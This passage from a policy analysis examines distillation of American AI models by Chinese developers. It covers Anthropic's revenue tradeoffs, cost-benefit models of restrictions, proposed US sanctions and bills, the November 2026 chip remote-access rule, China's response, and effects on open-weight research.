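In October, Anthropic said it had given up meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' paid traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens, according to 许. It did not give a dollar figure. The amount depends heavily on how much of the traffic was output, which costs five times as much as input at Fable 5.2's fast-mode rates.

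| One trillion tokens | Price at Fable 5.2's fast-mode list rates |
|---|---|
| 99% input and 1% output, as with agents on OpenRouter | $16.6 million |
| Half input and half output | $48 million |
| All output | $80 million |

Fast mode is a premium service, so most traffic would cost less. Caching lowers the price further. If nine-tenths of the input in the first row were cached at an eighth of the normal price, the total would fall to about $4 million. But distillers probably request more output than most agents do, because they train on the answers.

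Without caching, five trillion tokens at these rates would cost between $83 million and $400 million, or 0.5 to 2.4 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. That could be meaningful to a company, but it is less than the $600 million in pricing changes and discounts.

Revenue from customers who broke Anthropic's rules was also much larger, at about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, or 5 to 7 percent of nine-month revenue. Most of it probably did not come from the distillers Anthropic has named. The campaigns it disclosed in September involved very roughly 1.8 trillion to 4.8 trillion tokens, by the estimates used earlier for Chinese developers' training data. Even if these had all been output tokens billed at the fast-mode price, they would have cost at most about $380 million. Many distillers also shared flat-rate subscriptions, so they paid less than list prices.

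Anthropic booked this revenue before it cut off or limited the accounts, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The company expanded its enforcement in August and September and expects the share to shrink. It warned investors that enforcement could slow growth, though some of the customers might return through new accounts. Enforcement against everyone who breaks the rules could therefore cost Anthropic much more than refusing distillers does.

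How much profit Anthropic loses by refusing a distiller's revenue depends on whether it has spare computing capacity. It arranges most of its capacity 12 to 18 months in advance and buys more expensive short-term capacity when demand exceeds that. When its computers are fully used, refusing a distiller leaves room for another customer or saves the cost of extra capacity, so the company may lose very little. When computers are idle, nearly all the refused revenue would have been profit, because Anthropic has to pay for them anyway.

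### Working out the net value

A restriction is worth having for the developer if the losses it prevents are larger than its costs:

$$N = q\,d\,(\pi_1-\pi_2) \;-\; mR \;-\; fP \;-\; K$$

The first term is the expected loss avoided, where $q$ is the chance that the restriction delays the rival and $d$ is the delay in months. $R$ is the revenue refused, and $m$ is the share of it that would have been profit. $P$ is the profit from honest customers before development costs, and $f$ is the share of $P$ that the developer loses because the restriction drives some of those customers away. $K$ is the cost of running the defense.

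The table continues the earlier example, in which honest customers bring in $2.4 billion over the year if the rival takes six months to arrive. All the numbers are illustrative.

| | Base case | Distiller can easily switch to another provider | Restriction annoys many customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of delaying the rival by one month | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Expected loss avoided | $100 million | $20 million | $100 million |
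| Profit on refused sales (40% of $50 million) | −$20 million | −$20 million | −$20 million |
| Honest customers lost | −$12 million (0.5%) | −$12 million (0.5%) | −$96 million (4%) |
| Running costs | −$15 million | −$15 million | −$15 million |
| Net value | $53 million | −$27 million | −$31 million |

In the base case, the restriction pays for itself if it has at least a 24 percent chance of causing a one-month delay. It remains worthwhile as long as friction costs the developer less than about 2.7 percent of its profit from honest customers. If the developer had idle computers and lost the full $50 million on refused sales, the restriction's net value would fall to $23 million.

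A developer can measure its running costs and the revenue it refuses, but the other two terms are much harder to estimate. Anthropic cannot tell from its false positive rate, for example, how many customers will leave. A few of the developers who had to update their software for its new handling of reasoning may also have preferred to switch providers.

The length of the delay is even less certain, since the best evidence of any delay is The Business Times's anonymous source on Zhipu's GLM-5.5. But even a small effect could justify a large expense for a company of Anthropic's size. If Anthropic lost just 1 percent of one month's revenue because a rival arrived a month early, the loss would be about $57 million, the price of 3.4 trillion tokens with the mix of input and output that agents use.

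### Why developers may protect too little

CNAS considers developers to have strong incentives to stop distillation, but Anthropic said in October that incentives in the industry often discourage this, because defenses are expensive and distillers are paying customers. The two views are compatible if a distiller harms several developers but pays only one of them.

A developer that considers only its own profit will refuse a distiller when

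$$s\,q\,H > M$$

$H$ is the total loss that the distiller's new model would cause all developers, and $s$ is this developer's share of it. $M$ is the profit from selling to the distiller, and $q$ is the chance that refusing to sell would prevent the loss.

Suppose the total loss is $200 million and the profit on the sale is $20 million. If refusing were certain to stop the distiller, a developer that would bear 40 percent of the loss would refuse, because it would avoid an $80 million loss. A developer that would bear 5 percent would sell, because refusing would save it only $10 million. Now suppose the distiller has an 80 percent chance of finding another seller. Refusing then saves the larger developer only $16 million on average, so it sells too. Selling is sensible for each developer, even though developers as a group lose ten times what the sale earns.

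Moonshot's reported switch to Google's and Meta's models suggests that another seller is often available. Smaller companies may find it particularly difficult to turn distillers away, since a good detector costs about as much to build for a thousand customers as for a million. CNAS cites World Labs and Chai Discovery, two specialized American developers, as examples of possible targets that lack adequate defenses.

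The calculation also leaves out harm to people who neither sell nor buy AI models. If a distilled model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm. A developer may therefore spend too little on preventing dangerous copies even when it fully protects its own revenue.

### Why developers may protect too much

When a developer loses revenue to a cheaper rival, customers often benefit from lower prices. If competition reduces the earnings of the developer in the example by $200 million a month, much of that money stays with customers. The public as a whole is worse off only if the rival model is dangerous or if lower profits prevent the developer from building something valuable later. The developer counts the whole $200 million as a loss, so it has reason to restrict even harmless competitors.

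Security arguments can make a restriction on distillation or API access look more justified than it is. When Anthropic banned Chinese-controlled companies from its services in September 2025, it gave national security reasons but also warned that these companies could use distillation "to compete globally with trusted technology companies" based in the United States and allied countries. The second reason is commercial and would apply equally to a model that posed no security risk.

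Anthropic's motives are probably not purely commercial. *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway* (Constantin, July 2026) described the company as the odd one out in nearly every dispute over AI policy, including the one over open weights. OpenAI would also benefit from fewer cheap rivals, so commercial interest alone does not easily explain why Anthropic stands apart. But a restriction can reduce competition whatever its motive. One way to judge a security justification is to ask whether the developer would lift the restriction for a rival with excellent safeguards. The standard contracts contain no such exception.

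Restrictions may also hurt new companies more than established ones. Lambert writes in Interconnects that distillation can massively boost particular skills, especially for a developer that lacks a complete training process for them. Alibaba can pay for its own experts and reinforcement learning if it loses access to Claude, but a company with twenty employees may have no other way to catch up. If the restrictions worked equally well against both, they would leave the market with fewer, larger competitors.

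Prices could also fall more slowly. According to The Business Times, the new defenses threaten a key advantage of Chinese companies, their ability to develop competitive models at much lower cost. If Chinese companies lost that advantage, American developers would have less reason to cut prices. The effect would be smaller if American developers compete hard with one another, as Mowshowitz's account of Anthropic's third quarter suggests they do.

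### Who gains from cheap models

Cloud companies can profit from both closed American models and Chinese open-weight ones, because a customer who switches to an open-weight model may keep renting the same company's computers. But their long-term contracts with closed developers give them a stake in those developers' revenue. Anthropic's computing commitments are worth something to its suppliers only if it earns enough to pay them, and a supplier that other closed developers also owe money has even more to lose if prices collapse.

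OpenRouter takes a fee of about 5 percent on the traffic it handles, according to the market researcher Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth*. A distiller who spent $10 million through OpenRouter would earn it about $500,000, which gives it a reason not to scrutinize such customers closely. But closed models account for nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter. If the fee is the same for every model, they also generate nearly three-quarters of its fees, or about $1.2 million a week at November's prices. CNAS argues that routing services have a reason to cooperate because they depend on access to American models. The fees suggest that CNAS is right and that a credible threat to withdraw a model would outweigh the income from most distillers.

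Business customers gain from cheaper rivals even if they never use them, because they can negotiate a discount by threatening to switch. At OpenRouter's average prices, a company whose agents process 100 billion tokens a month would pay about $48,000 for closed models and $6,000 for open-weight ones. If the cheaper models make mistakes that take an engineer a week to fix, the company may well prefer the expensive ones, though it would still want both to exist. Its main concern about restrictions is that they could interrupt its own work or make it harder to change providers.

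Start-ups that build on cheap models could lose the most from better defenses against distillation. TBPN Digest reports that David Heinemeier Hansson, the founder of the software company 37signals, made Moonshot's Kimi K2 his everyday model for production work. Better defenses might delay or weaken K2's successor, though they would not take away K2 itself, since anyone can keep a copy of its weights. A start-up that had set its prices expecting cheap models to keep improving would then have to charge more or accept a smaller profit. A start-up that sells access to its own specialized model also wants cheap models to build with, but it needs to stop competitors from copying the result.

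## Sanctions, export rules and other government measures

A developer can punish a Chinese company for distilling its models only by closing the company's accounts, and the company can then try another developer. The US government can impose rules on every American seller at once and penalize the company itself. By early December 2026, it had publicly accused Chinese companies of distillation several times, but it does not appear to have sanctioned any of them for it.

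### From the April memorandum to the September advisory

The White House set out its policy on 23 April 2026 in National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4). ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’ to Distill AI* quotes Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, as writing that campaigns run mainly from China were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" against American models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* lists four commitments he made. The administration would tell AI companies who the distillers were and how they worked, help the companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

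Only the fourth commitment concerns penalties, and it commits the government merely to considering them. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, called the plan "a little governmental fist-shaking" that would not frighten Chinese laboratories. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a March memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), had already asked the government to consider sanctions. In a follow-up, IAPS wanted the government to supplement NSTM-4 with specific accountability mechanisms and a policy on distillers' access to chips.

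On 24 April, the State Department told its diplomats around the world to raise the issue with their foreign counterparts, and it prepared a separate message for Beijing, according to The Express Tribune's *US flags DeepSeek, Chinese firms over AI theft allegations* (2026). In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Claude Fable to build Kimi K3. Johnson's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) reported the accusation six days after K3's release.

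The most detailed accusation is the joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI released on 8 September. It names the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun, and lists the American models each allegedly used. Moonshot alone allegedly distilled 18, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies claim that distillation forms "the core" of these companies' development strategy, but lists of models and token counts are not enough to establish that.

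The agencies also wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies presented this as an inference and gave no direct evidence of state direction. The difference between awareness and direction matters for sanctions because a government that only knows about its companies' campaigns may be able to stop them, but is not responsible in the same way as one that ordered them.

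No penalties appear to have followed the advisory. Timing may be part of the reason. According to Daily Maverick (2026), the accusation came shortly before Chinese President Xi Jinping's planned visit to the United States and while the two governments were preparing a dialogue on AI safety. On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to put the laboratories involved on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to whom exporters need a license to send controlled items. Five days later, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China recommended that the government "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction". Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025, but Commerce listed it for helping to modernize the Chinese military.

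### Bills before Congress

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) would turn much of NSTM-4 into law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously on 22 April, the day before the White House published the memorandum. As Just Security explains, most of the bill concerns gathering evidence. Within 180 days, the executive branch would have to identify the foreign entities that had extracted capabilities from American frontier models and those that had supplied them with fraudulent accounts. It would publish their names in an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List", report to Congress 30 days later and update the report every year for three years.

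The committee that decides additions to the Entity List would have to vote on whether to add each identified company and certain majority-owned affiliates. The president could also choose to freeze the company's property. Developers would get a confidential channel for sending evidence to the government.

The Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) is narrower but in one respect more important, because it would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over remote access to controlled items, including access through cloud services and APIs. Commerce does not currently treat such access as an export.

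Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. In the spring, Just Security reported that the House might add the model theft bill to the annual defense authorization bill. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill by mid-October. That month, Johnson (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that a newer bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write guidance on distillation. The newer bill resembles IAPS's proposal for minimum defensive standards, which would mainly help smaller providers that lack the expertise to design their own defenses.

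### What each measure would stop

| Measure | What it prohibits | Whom it binds | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Supplying controlled items to a listed party without a license | Anyone exporting or passing on those items, even abroad | Answers sent through an API |
| Remote Access Security Act (proposed) | Unlicensed remote access, where Commerce chooses to require a license | Providers of remote access to controlled items | Customers who hide who they are |
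| Emergency ban on services (proposed) | Selling AI answers or computing to named companies | US persons and anyone on US territory | Foreign sellers and disguised customers |
| Blocking sanctions | Nearly all dealings with the target | US persons directly, and many foreign banks in practice | Copies of open-weight models already downloaded |
| Criminal prosecution | Fraud and unauthorized access | People whom an American court can reach | Defendants who stay in China |
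| Intelligence support | Nothing | Nobody | Whatever companies fail to act on |

The Commerce Department can add a company to the Entity List if it has reasonable cause to believe, "based on specific and articulable facts", that the company is acting against US security or foreign policy interests. Anyone supplying the company with controlled items then needs a license, and Just Security and CNAS recommend that Commerce normally refuse to grant one.

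When Claude answers a prompt from Beijing, the chips stay in the data center and only text crosses the border. The Commerce Department does not count that service as a controlled item. Listing a company would give an American provider reasons to screen its customers and avoid bad publicity, but according to CNAS it might not prohibit the provider from answering that company's requests.

Zhipu's record suggests that being on the Entity List does not prevent a company from distilling models. Zhipu had been listed for well over a year when, by Anthropic's account, it distilled Claude on a large scale in the summer of 2026. The September advisory also accuses it of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A listing may still limit what a company can do with the text it collects, because advanced chips become harder to buy.

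Listed companies have also set up new, unlisted subsidiaries within weeks, according to research by the risk intelligence company Kharon, cited by Just Security. A Commerce rule would extend each listing to any company at least half owned by listed parties, but Commerce suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

**Emergency powers.** The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and then restrict Americans' dealings with the foreigners responsible. CNAS wants an order that would let the government bar American companies from selling AI model outputs or computing power to designated developers. The president could issue it without waiting for Congress.

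Such a ban would change little for Anthropic, which already refuses to serve Chinese-controlled companies. It would matter more for a provider that is willing to sell to a distiller because it expects the distiller to find another seller anyway. If the law required all American providers to refuse, that provider would lose its reason to sell. But resellers would weaken this ban as they weaken regional ones, because a provider can obey it only when it knows who the customer is.

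**Blocking sanctions** are much harsher. The US government freezes the target's property within US jurisdiction and prohibits Americans from nearly all dealings with it. The sanctions also cover any company the target owns at least half of, so it can't easily avoid them by creating new subsidiaries. Foreign banks often avoid the target too, because they fear losing access to the US financial system.

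Blocking a Chinese developer would also harm American companies. Just Security warns that it would raise hard questions for firms whose products run on the developer's open-weight models, and would disrupt payments, hosting and licensing. The government could reduce the damage with transition periods and licenses for specified uses.

The government might not need a new emergency order to impose such sanctions. An existing order on cyberattacks covers the theft of economic resources by computer and, according to Just Security, might apply, but it allows only full blocking. IAPS prefers the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, under which the president must impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions on foreigners who knowingly engage in or benefit from serious trade secret theft. That law also covers those who give the theft significant support, so it could reach resellers.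 The government first used it in February 2026.

That law applies only to trade secrets, however, and IAPS concedes that treating a collection of model outputs as a trade secret would be a novel interpretation. Sokhansanj worries that if the government adopted this interpretation to punish Chinese companies, the interpretation would spread to private lawsuits and other legislation. American developers might then gain a property right in outputs without public debate about whether they should have one.

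**Prosecution.** Besides computer fraud, CNAS suggests charging people with wire fraud for using false credentials and with money laundering for handling the payments. All these charges would mainly threaten resellers. CNAS scanned the internet for two Chinese-made programs that resellers commonly use and found an unusually high number of installations in Hong Kong and Singapore. The Justice Department could ask both places for legal assistance, though Hong Kong seems unlikely to help with a case against mainland AI companies.

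A civil case that Microsoft brought in December 2024 illustrates the difficulty of taking legal action against resellers. The case was over a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, which customers used to make sexual deepfakes. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. Even a successful case may not stop resellers for long, since they often start again under a new company name.

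**Intelligence support.** The government can also help companies recognize distillers. A developer may see 500 accounts with similar prompts without knowing who owns them, while the NSA may know that they belong to a reseller with a particular Chinese customer. CNAS recommends sharing such information with developers in unclassified form, through an NSA center that already does this for defense contractors. It also recommends that the government sponsor security clearances for a few employees at the largest AI companies.

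The September advisory is an early example of this support, but one of its recommendations is troubling. The agencies advise providers to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, for instance by reducing the depth of the model's reasoning. SecureWorld notes that the agencies want safety researchers and outside evaluators informed of such changes, which assumes that providers can tell these groups apart from distillers. An honest customer who is wrongly given weaker answers may just conclude that the model is bad, whereas one whose account is closed by mistake knows that something is wrong and can complain.

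### Escalation in stages

Just Security and CNAS both want to start with limited penalties and threaten worse. They would begin with different targets.

| Stage | Just Security | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| First | Put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List | Block resellers involved in documented campaigns, and bar US companies from selling AI answers or computing to the Chinese developers |
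| Intermediate | Bar US cloud companies from providing computing for training, and block proxy operators and the individual executives and engineers responsible | None |
| Last | Block the laboratories, and threaten foreign cloud companies and chip smugglers that help them | Block the laboratories |

CNAS would also put foreign resellers and careless routing services on the Entity List. Its first stage is better aimed at distillation because it targets intermediaries and the sale of answers, while Just Security's first stage mostly restricts hardware. The proposals are not independent, since CNAS acknowledges drawing on work by the Law Reform Institute, where the Just Security writer also works.

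The reason for going in stages is that a laboratory will stop only if stopping improves its position. Let $G$ be what it gains by continuing to distill and $S$ what sanctions would cost it. If the chance of sanctions is $p_c$ when it continues and $p_s$ when it stops, it should stop when

$$(p_c - p_s)\,S > G$$

Suppose continuing to distill is worth $100 million to a laboratory and sanctions would cost it $500 million. If the chance of sanctions is 50 percent for a laboratory that continues and 10 percent for one that stops, stopping avoids an expected loss of $200 million, so the laboratory should stop. If Congress made sanctions automatic for past campaigns, stopping would not lower the chance of sanctions, and the laboratory would have no reason to change. This is why Just Security approves of the model theft bill's use of "may", which makes sanctions optional. The threat also has to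 be believable. If a laboratory that continues faces only a 15 percent chance of sanctions, stopping avoids an expected loss of just $25 million, and the laboratory will continue.

Months of accusations without penalties have probably lowered Chinese companies' estimate of $p_c$. $p_s$ is also a problem, because a laboratory that stops may be unable to prove it. A proposal in Just Security would reduce the pressure in return for "verifiable commitments", but American officials cannot inspect a Chinese company's training data, and a laboratory can buy transcripts from a vendor without opening any accounts.

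Sanctions on named companies also don't reach companies that gain Claude's capabilities indirectly. Once one laboratory has trained a model on Claude's outputs and published the weights, other Chinese companies can distill that model. Just Security cites an analysis by a Taiwanese research institute that found capabilities spreading this way. A penalty might deter the first laboratory from another campaign, but it would not remove the published model from circulation.

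### Whether companies can manage alone

IAPS gives three reasons for government involvement. First, the Chinese military uses models from at least one of the accused companies, DeepSeek, which makes distillation a matter of national defense. Second, distillers knowingly broke the terms of service because they expected trivial consequences. Third, resellers profit from unauthorized access, and no developer can control them. CNAS adds that developers cannot compel anyone and that the government, which has legal and diplomatic power, cannot see the traffic that developers see.

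These arguments were made between March and June 2026, before the companies strengthened their defenses. Just Security's claim in March that private defenses had "proven insufficient" was reasonable at the time, but by October Anthropic was reporting that distillers obtained far less of its models' reasoning. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, considers the problem ultimately technical, and Anthropic's results give that view some support. However, they concern only hidden reasoning, and no technical measure gives a small provider a reason to refuse a distiller's money. Government action is now easier to justify for dealing with resellers and helping providers coordinate than for protecting reasoning traces.

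Sokhansanj supports helping with coordination and prosecuting fraudulent access, but he would measure the harm before adding stronger restrictions. He suggests that CAISI, the government's AI testing body, investigate whether distillation materially improves dangerous capabilities and whether it passes on or removes safeguards. CAISI would also examine whether existing open-weight models would help a distiller just as much, and which kinds of access matter most. He thinks sanctions may work better as punishment or foreign policy than as a way to stop distillation.

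CNAS argues that policymakers "cannot wait for complete information". Waiting does carry a risk, because nobody can recall a capable model once its weights are public. But the argument for speed is stronger for reversible measures with few drawbacks than for blocking a major company, which could bring retaliation. Just Security identifies China's controls on critical minerals as the most serious threat. American AI companies sell little in China, so Beijing has few ways to hurt them directly, but the United States has almost no capacity to separate heavy rare earths.

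The model theft bill offers a partial compromise. Its assessment would have to examine the role of distillation in each laboratory's development, which Just Security, although it supports sanctions, admits the public record does not yet show. If the findings came before the sanctions decisions, the bill would meet much of Sokhansanj's demand. But 180 days is a short time for that kind of research, and the officials doing it would work for a government that has already called distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

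### China's position and its own export rules

China's Ministry of Commerce first responded directly to the accusation about Kimi K3 in July. It denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to the introduction to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Criticizes US 'Smearing, Sanction Threats' Against Chinese AI Firms* (2026) reports that the ministry also said many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

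After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a normal technical and commercial matter and accused the United States of trying to preserve a monopoly in computing power and data. The ministry offered talks but promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)).

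Like the earlier reply in Chinese state media, the ministry's statement, as Xinhua reported it, does not address the allegation about false accounts. The comparison with American companies is also weaker than it sounds, because many Chinese models are open-weight and have permissive licenses, so an American company can usually distill them without deceiving anyone. The ministry's legal argument is stronger, since no court has ruled that distillation is theft.

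China has proposed its own export controls. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that a draft of 16 October covers 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use one through a website, app or API. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. Exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

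Under the draft, a Chinese developer could apparently need a license to install a restricted model on servers in Singapore, but not to answer requests from Singapore on servers in China. An American company could therefore distill the model through its API without an export license, although the developer's terms might forbid it. The exemption fits the ministry's claim that distillation is normal, but a simpler explanation is that Chinese developers want to keep selling to foreign customers.

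Neither American nor Chinese export rules currently cover answers sent through an API, but both may change. The Remote Access Security Act would let the US Commerce Department control such access, and future American controls and sanctions are likely to aim more directly at models and algorithms, according to a commentary from Fudan University. China has reportedly considered restricting foreigners' access to its most advanced models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's report.

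## Conflicts with other national security aims

The US government wants to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. It also wants to limit China's supply of advanced chips, sell American AI abroad, support open research at home and keep its dealings with Beijing manageable. Restricting distillation can help one of these aims and hinder another, and all of them compete for the same officials, security staff and bargaining power.

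### Chip export controls

Restrictions on outputs and restrictions on chips partly support each other. In March, IAPS argued that distillation partly gets around chip controls, because a company can approximate a frontier model's abilities through an API. It cited Epoch AI data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic had together spent more than $18 billion since 2024 on computing power for research and development. A distiller gets some of the benefit of that spending without owning the chips. But it still needs chips to train on the text and to run the finished model for customers, so CNAS wants the United States to strengthen its chip controls while acting against distillation.

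How much computing power distillation saves depends on how good the distiller's own model is. Training a model takes roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens. Suppose a company trains a model with 50 billion such parameters on 400 billion distilled tokens, near the middle of the range estimated earlier for Moonshot's summer campaign. At 40 percent of peak speed, that would take about 84,000 hours on a single Nvidia H200 chip.

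Without distillation, the company would have to generate the text itself. Generating text takes about a third as many operations as training on it, but uses the chips less efficiently. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) reports that models typically process existing text 3 to 10 times faster than they generate new text. The table applies that range.

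| Task (illustrative) | H200 chip-hours | Time on 760 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Training on 400 billion distilled tokens | 84,000 | 5 days |
| Writing those tokens with a model of the same size | 84,000 to 280,000 | 5 to 15 days |
| Writing them if only one answer in 50 is good enough to keep | 4.2 million to 14 million | 8 months to 2 years |
| Pre-training the model on 30 trillion tokens | 6.3 million | 11 months |

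Distillation weakens the chip controls most when the student model is far behind the teacher, because a company whose own model seldom writes text as good as the teacher's could save about as much computing power as pre-training takes. The company would save little if its model could already write such text.

The last column uses 760 chips because a new US rule on overseas data centers sets its limit at about that level.

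### The rule of 19 November 2026

The United States restricts exports of its best chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent them in other countries. The Business Times, citing The New York Times, reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Malaysian data center. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that a US agency was mapping such arrangements after Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention to them.

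The Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), responded with a rule that took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

The rule regulates the chips in a data center. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone exporting advanced chips or transferring them abroad needs a license if they know the data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these countries.

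"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H200 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H200s. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder for a customer to stay under the limit by renting at several sites.

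Data centers that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS considers these countries likely routes to China. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt, but exporters must report the transactions. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January, so the details may change.

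The rule depends on exporters knowing who will use the chips, so shell companies could weaken it much as resellers weaken regional bans on AI models. It also leaves a gap in the United States, where Chinese companies may legally build data centers and use them from abroad (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, *No Red Flags*, 2026). The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap.

Smuggling is another gap. Nanos and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that would be 750,000 to 1 million chips. Part of their evidence is that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports sending to China. The discrepancy is good evidence that goods travel through other countries, but a weak measure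 of how many AI chips do. China records where a server was made, Taiwan records where it was first sent, and the category includes ordinary servers.

### Which restriction buys more delay

The chip rule probably causes more delay than the restrictions on outputs. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow by at least six months if it loses all its overseas computing power. The best evidence that distillation defenses cause delay is the late arrival of Zhipu's model, which could have other causes.

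But the chip rule also costs more. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or canceled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Spread over Moonshot's six months of delay, that is about $2.1 billion a month. Refusing distillers' traffic costs Anthropic perhaps $83 million to $400 million, by the estimates in the discussion of revenue. At $400 million, refusal would cost less per month of delay than the chip rule if it delayed Chinese companies by more than six days. If Anthropic lost all the revenue it earned from customers who broke its rules, up to $2.3 billion, refusal would need to delay them by about five weeks.

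This comparison is crude. The $12.58 billion is revenue, and some of it will return when data centers find new tenants. The Business Times reports that the hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, as one would expect if Chinese customers were leaving. The lower price benefits everyone else who rents chips. The distillation figures also leave out OpenAI's costs and the inconvenience to honest customers. Still, the burden of restricting outputs seems small enough that even a short delay could justify it, and dropping the restrictions would do nothing to strengthen the chip controls.

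Direct chip sales conflict more clearly with the effort against distillation. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced presumed refusal with case-by-case review for exports of certain chips to China. The Institute for Security and Technology says in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that selling H200s gives China high-end chips it would not otherwise have, helping it develop better frontier models. Those chips also make collected outputs more useful, because companies can train larger student models and do more reinforcement learning. The government may therefore refuse to let one Chinese company rent H200s in Malaysia while licensing another to import them.

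### Worldwide use of American AI

When BIS announced the November rule, it said the United States was "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology". Foreign customers bring American developers revenue, and they become harder for a rival to win once they have built their software around an American model. A customer that American companies turn away can download a Chinese open-weight model without an identity check.

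The rules that enforce regional bans also affect customers outside the banned countries. Anthropic's ownership rule and identity checks, for example, can shut out companies and individuals in countries where Claude is available. Even a foreign company that passes every check may hesitate to depend on a provider that could suddenly close its account.

Price probably drives more customers to Chinese models than access rules do. American companies face no regional ban, yet they sent more than half of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models in July. If restrictions on distillation weakened or delayed the next Chinese models, American developers could gain more foreign customers than they lose to access checks, though nobody has measured either effect.

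An analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cited by Wildeford and Bearman, found that Russian military developers were adapting Qwen, DeepSeek and other Chinese open-weight models for use in Ukraine. An American developer that sells to a Chinese distiller may therefore indirectly help Russia, a country it refuses to serve.

The chip rule may hurt American exports more than any check on API customers would. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks paused loans for related projects. A Thai company with no Chinese customers could lose its order because of what other data centers did. Because the rule exempts American-owned buyers, an American cloud company can equip a data center in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. This promotes American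 technology but gives the host country a reason to look for another supplier.

### Open-weight models and research in the United States

American open-weight developers also depend on distillation, often from Chinese models. Lambert writes in Interconnects that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia is unusual in publishing its post-training data, so other American models may have similar origins that outsiders cannot see.

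A Chinese developer might train on Claude's answers without permission and publish the resulting model, which an American company might then distill legally. If the law treated the Chinese model as stolen property, the American model could become suspect too.

Lambert fears unclear liability and paperwork that small open-source contributors cannot manage, though he does not expect Congress to ban open models outright. If nearly all Chinese open-weight models became unusable in the United States, he expects that widely used replacements would take more than six months to build and that many researchers would meanwhile move to closed platforms or other fields. Chinese companies would probably continue distilling regardless, so the rules could hurt American research more than China's.

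The model theft bill does not go that far, but IAPS has proposed two amendments that would widen its effects. One would bar federal agencies from using models from the foreign companies the bill targets, with exemptions for national security and research. The other would treat those companies as having engaged in activity connected to trade secret theft, allowing the president to sanction them under an existing law.

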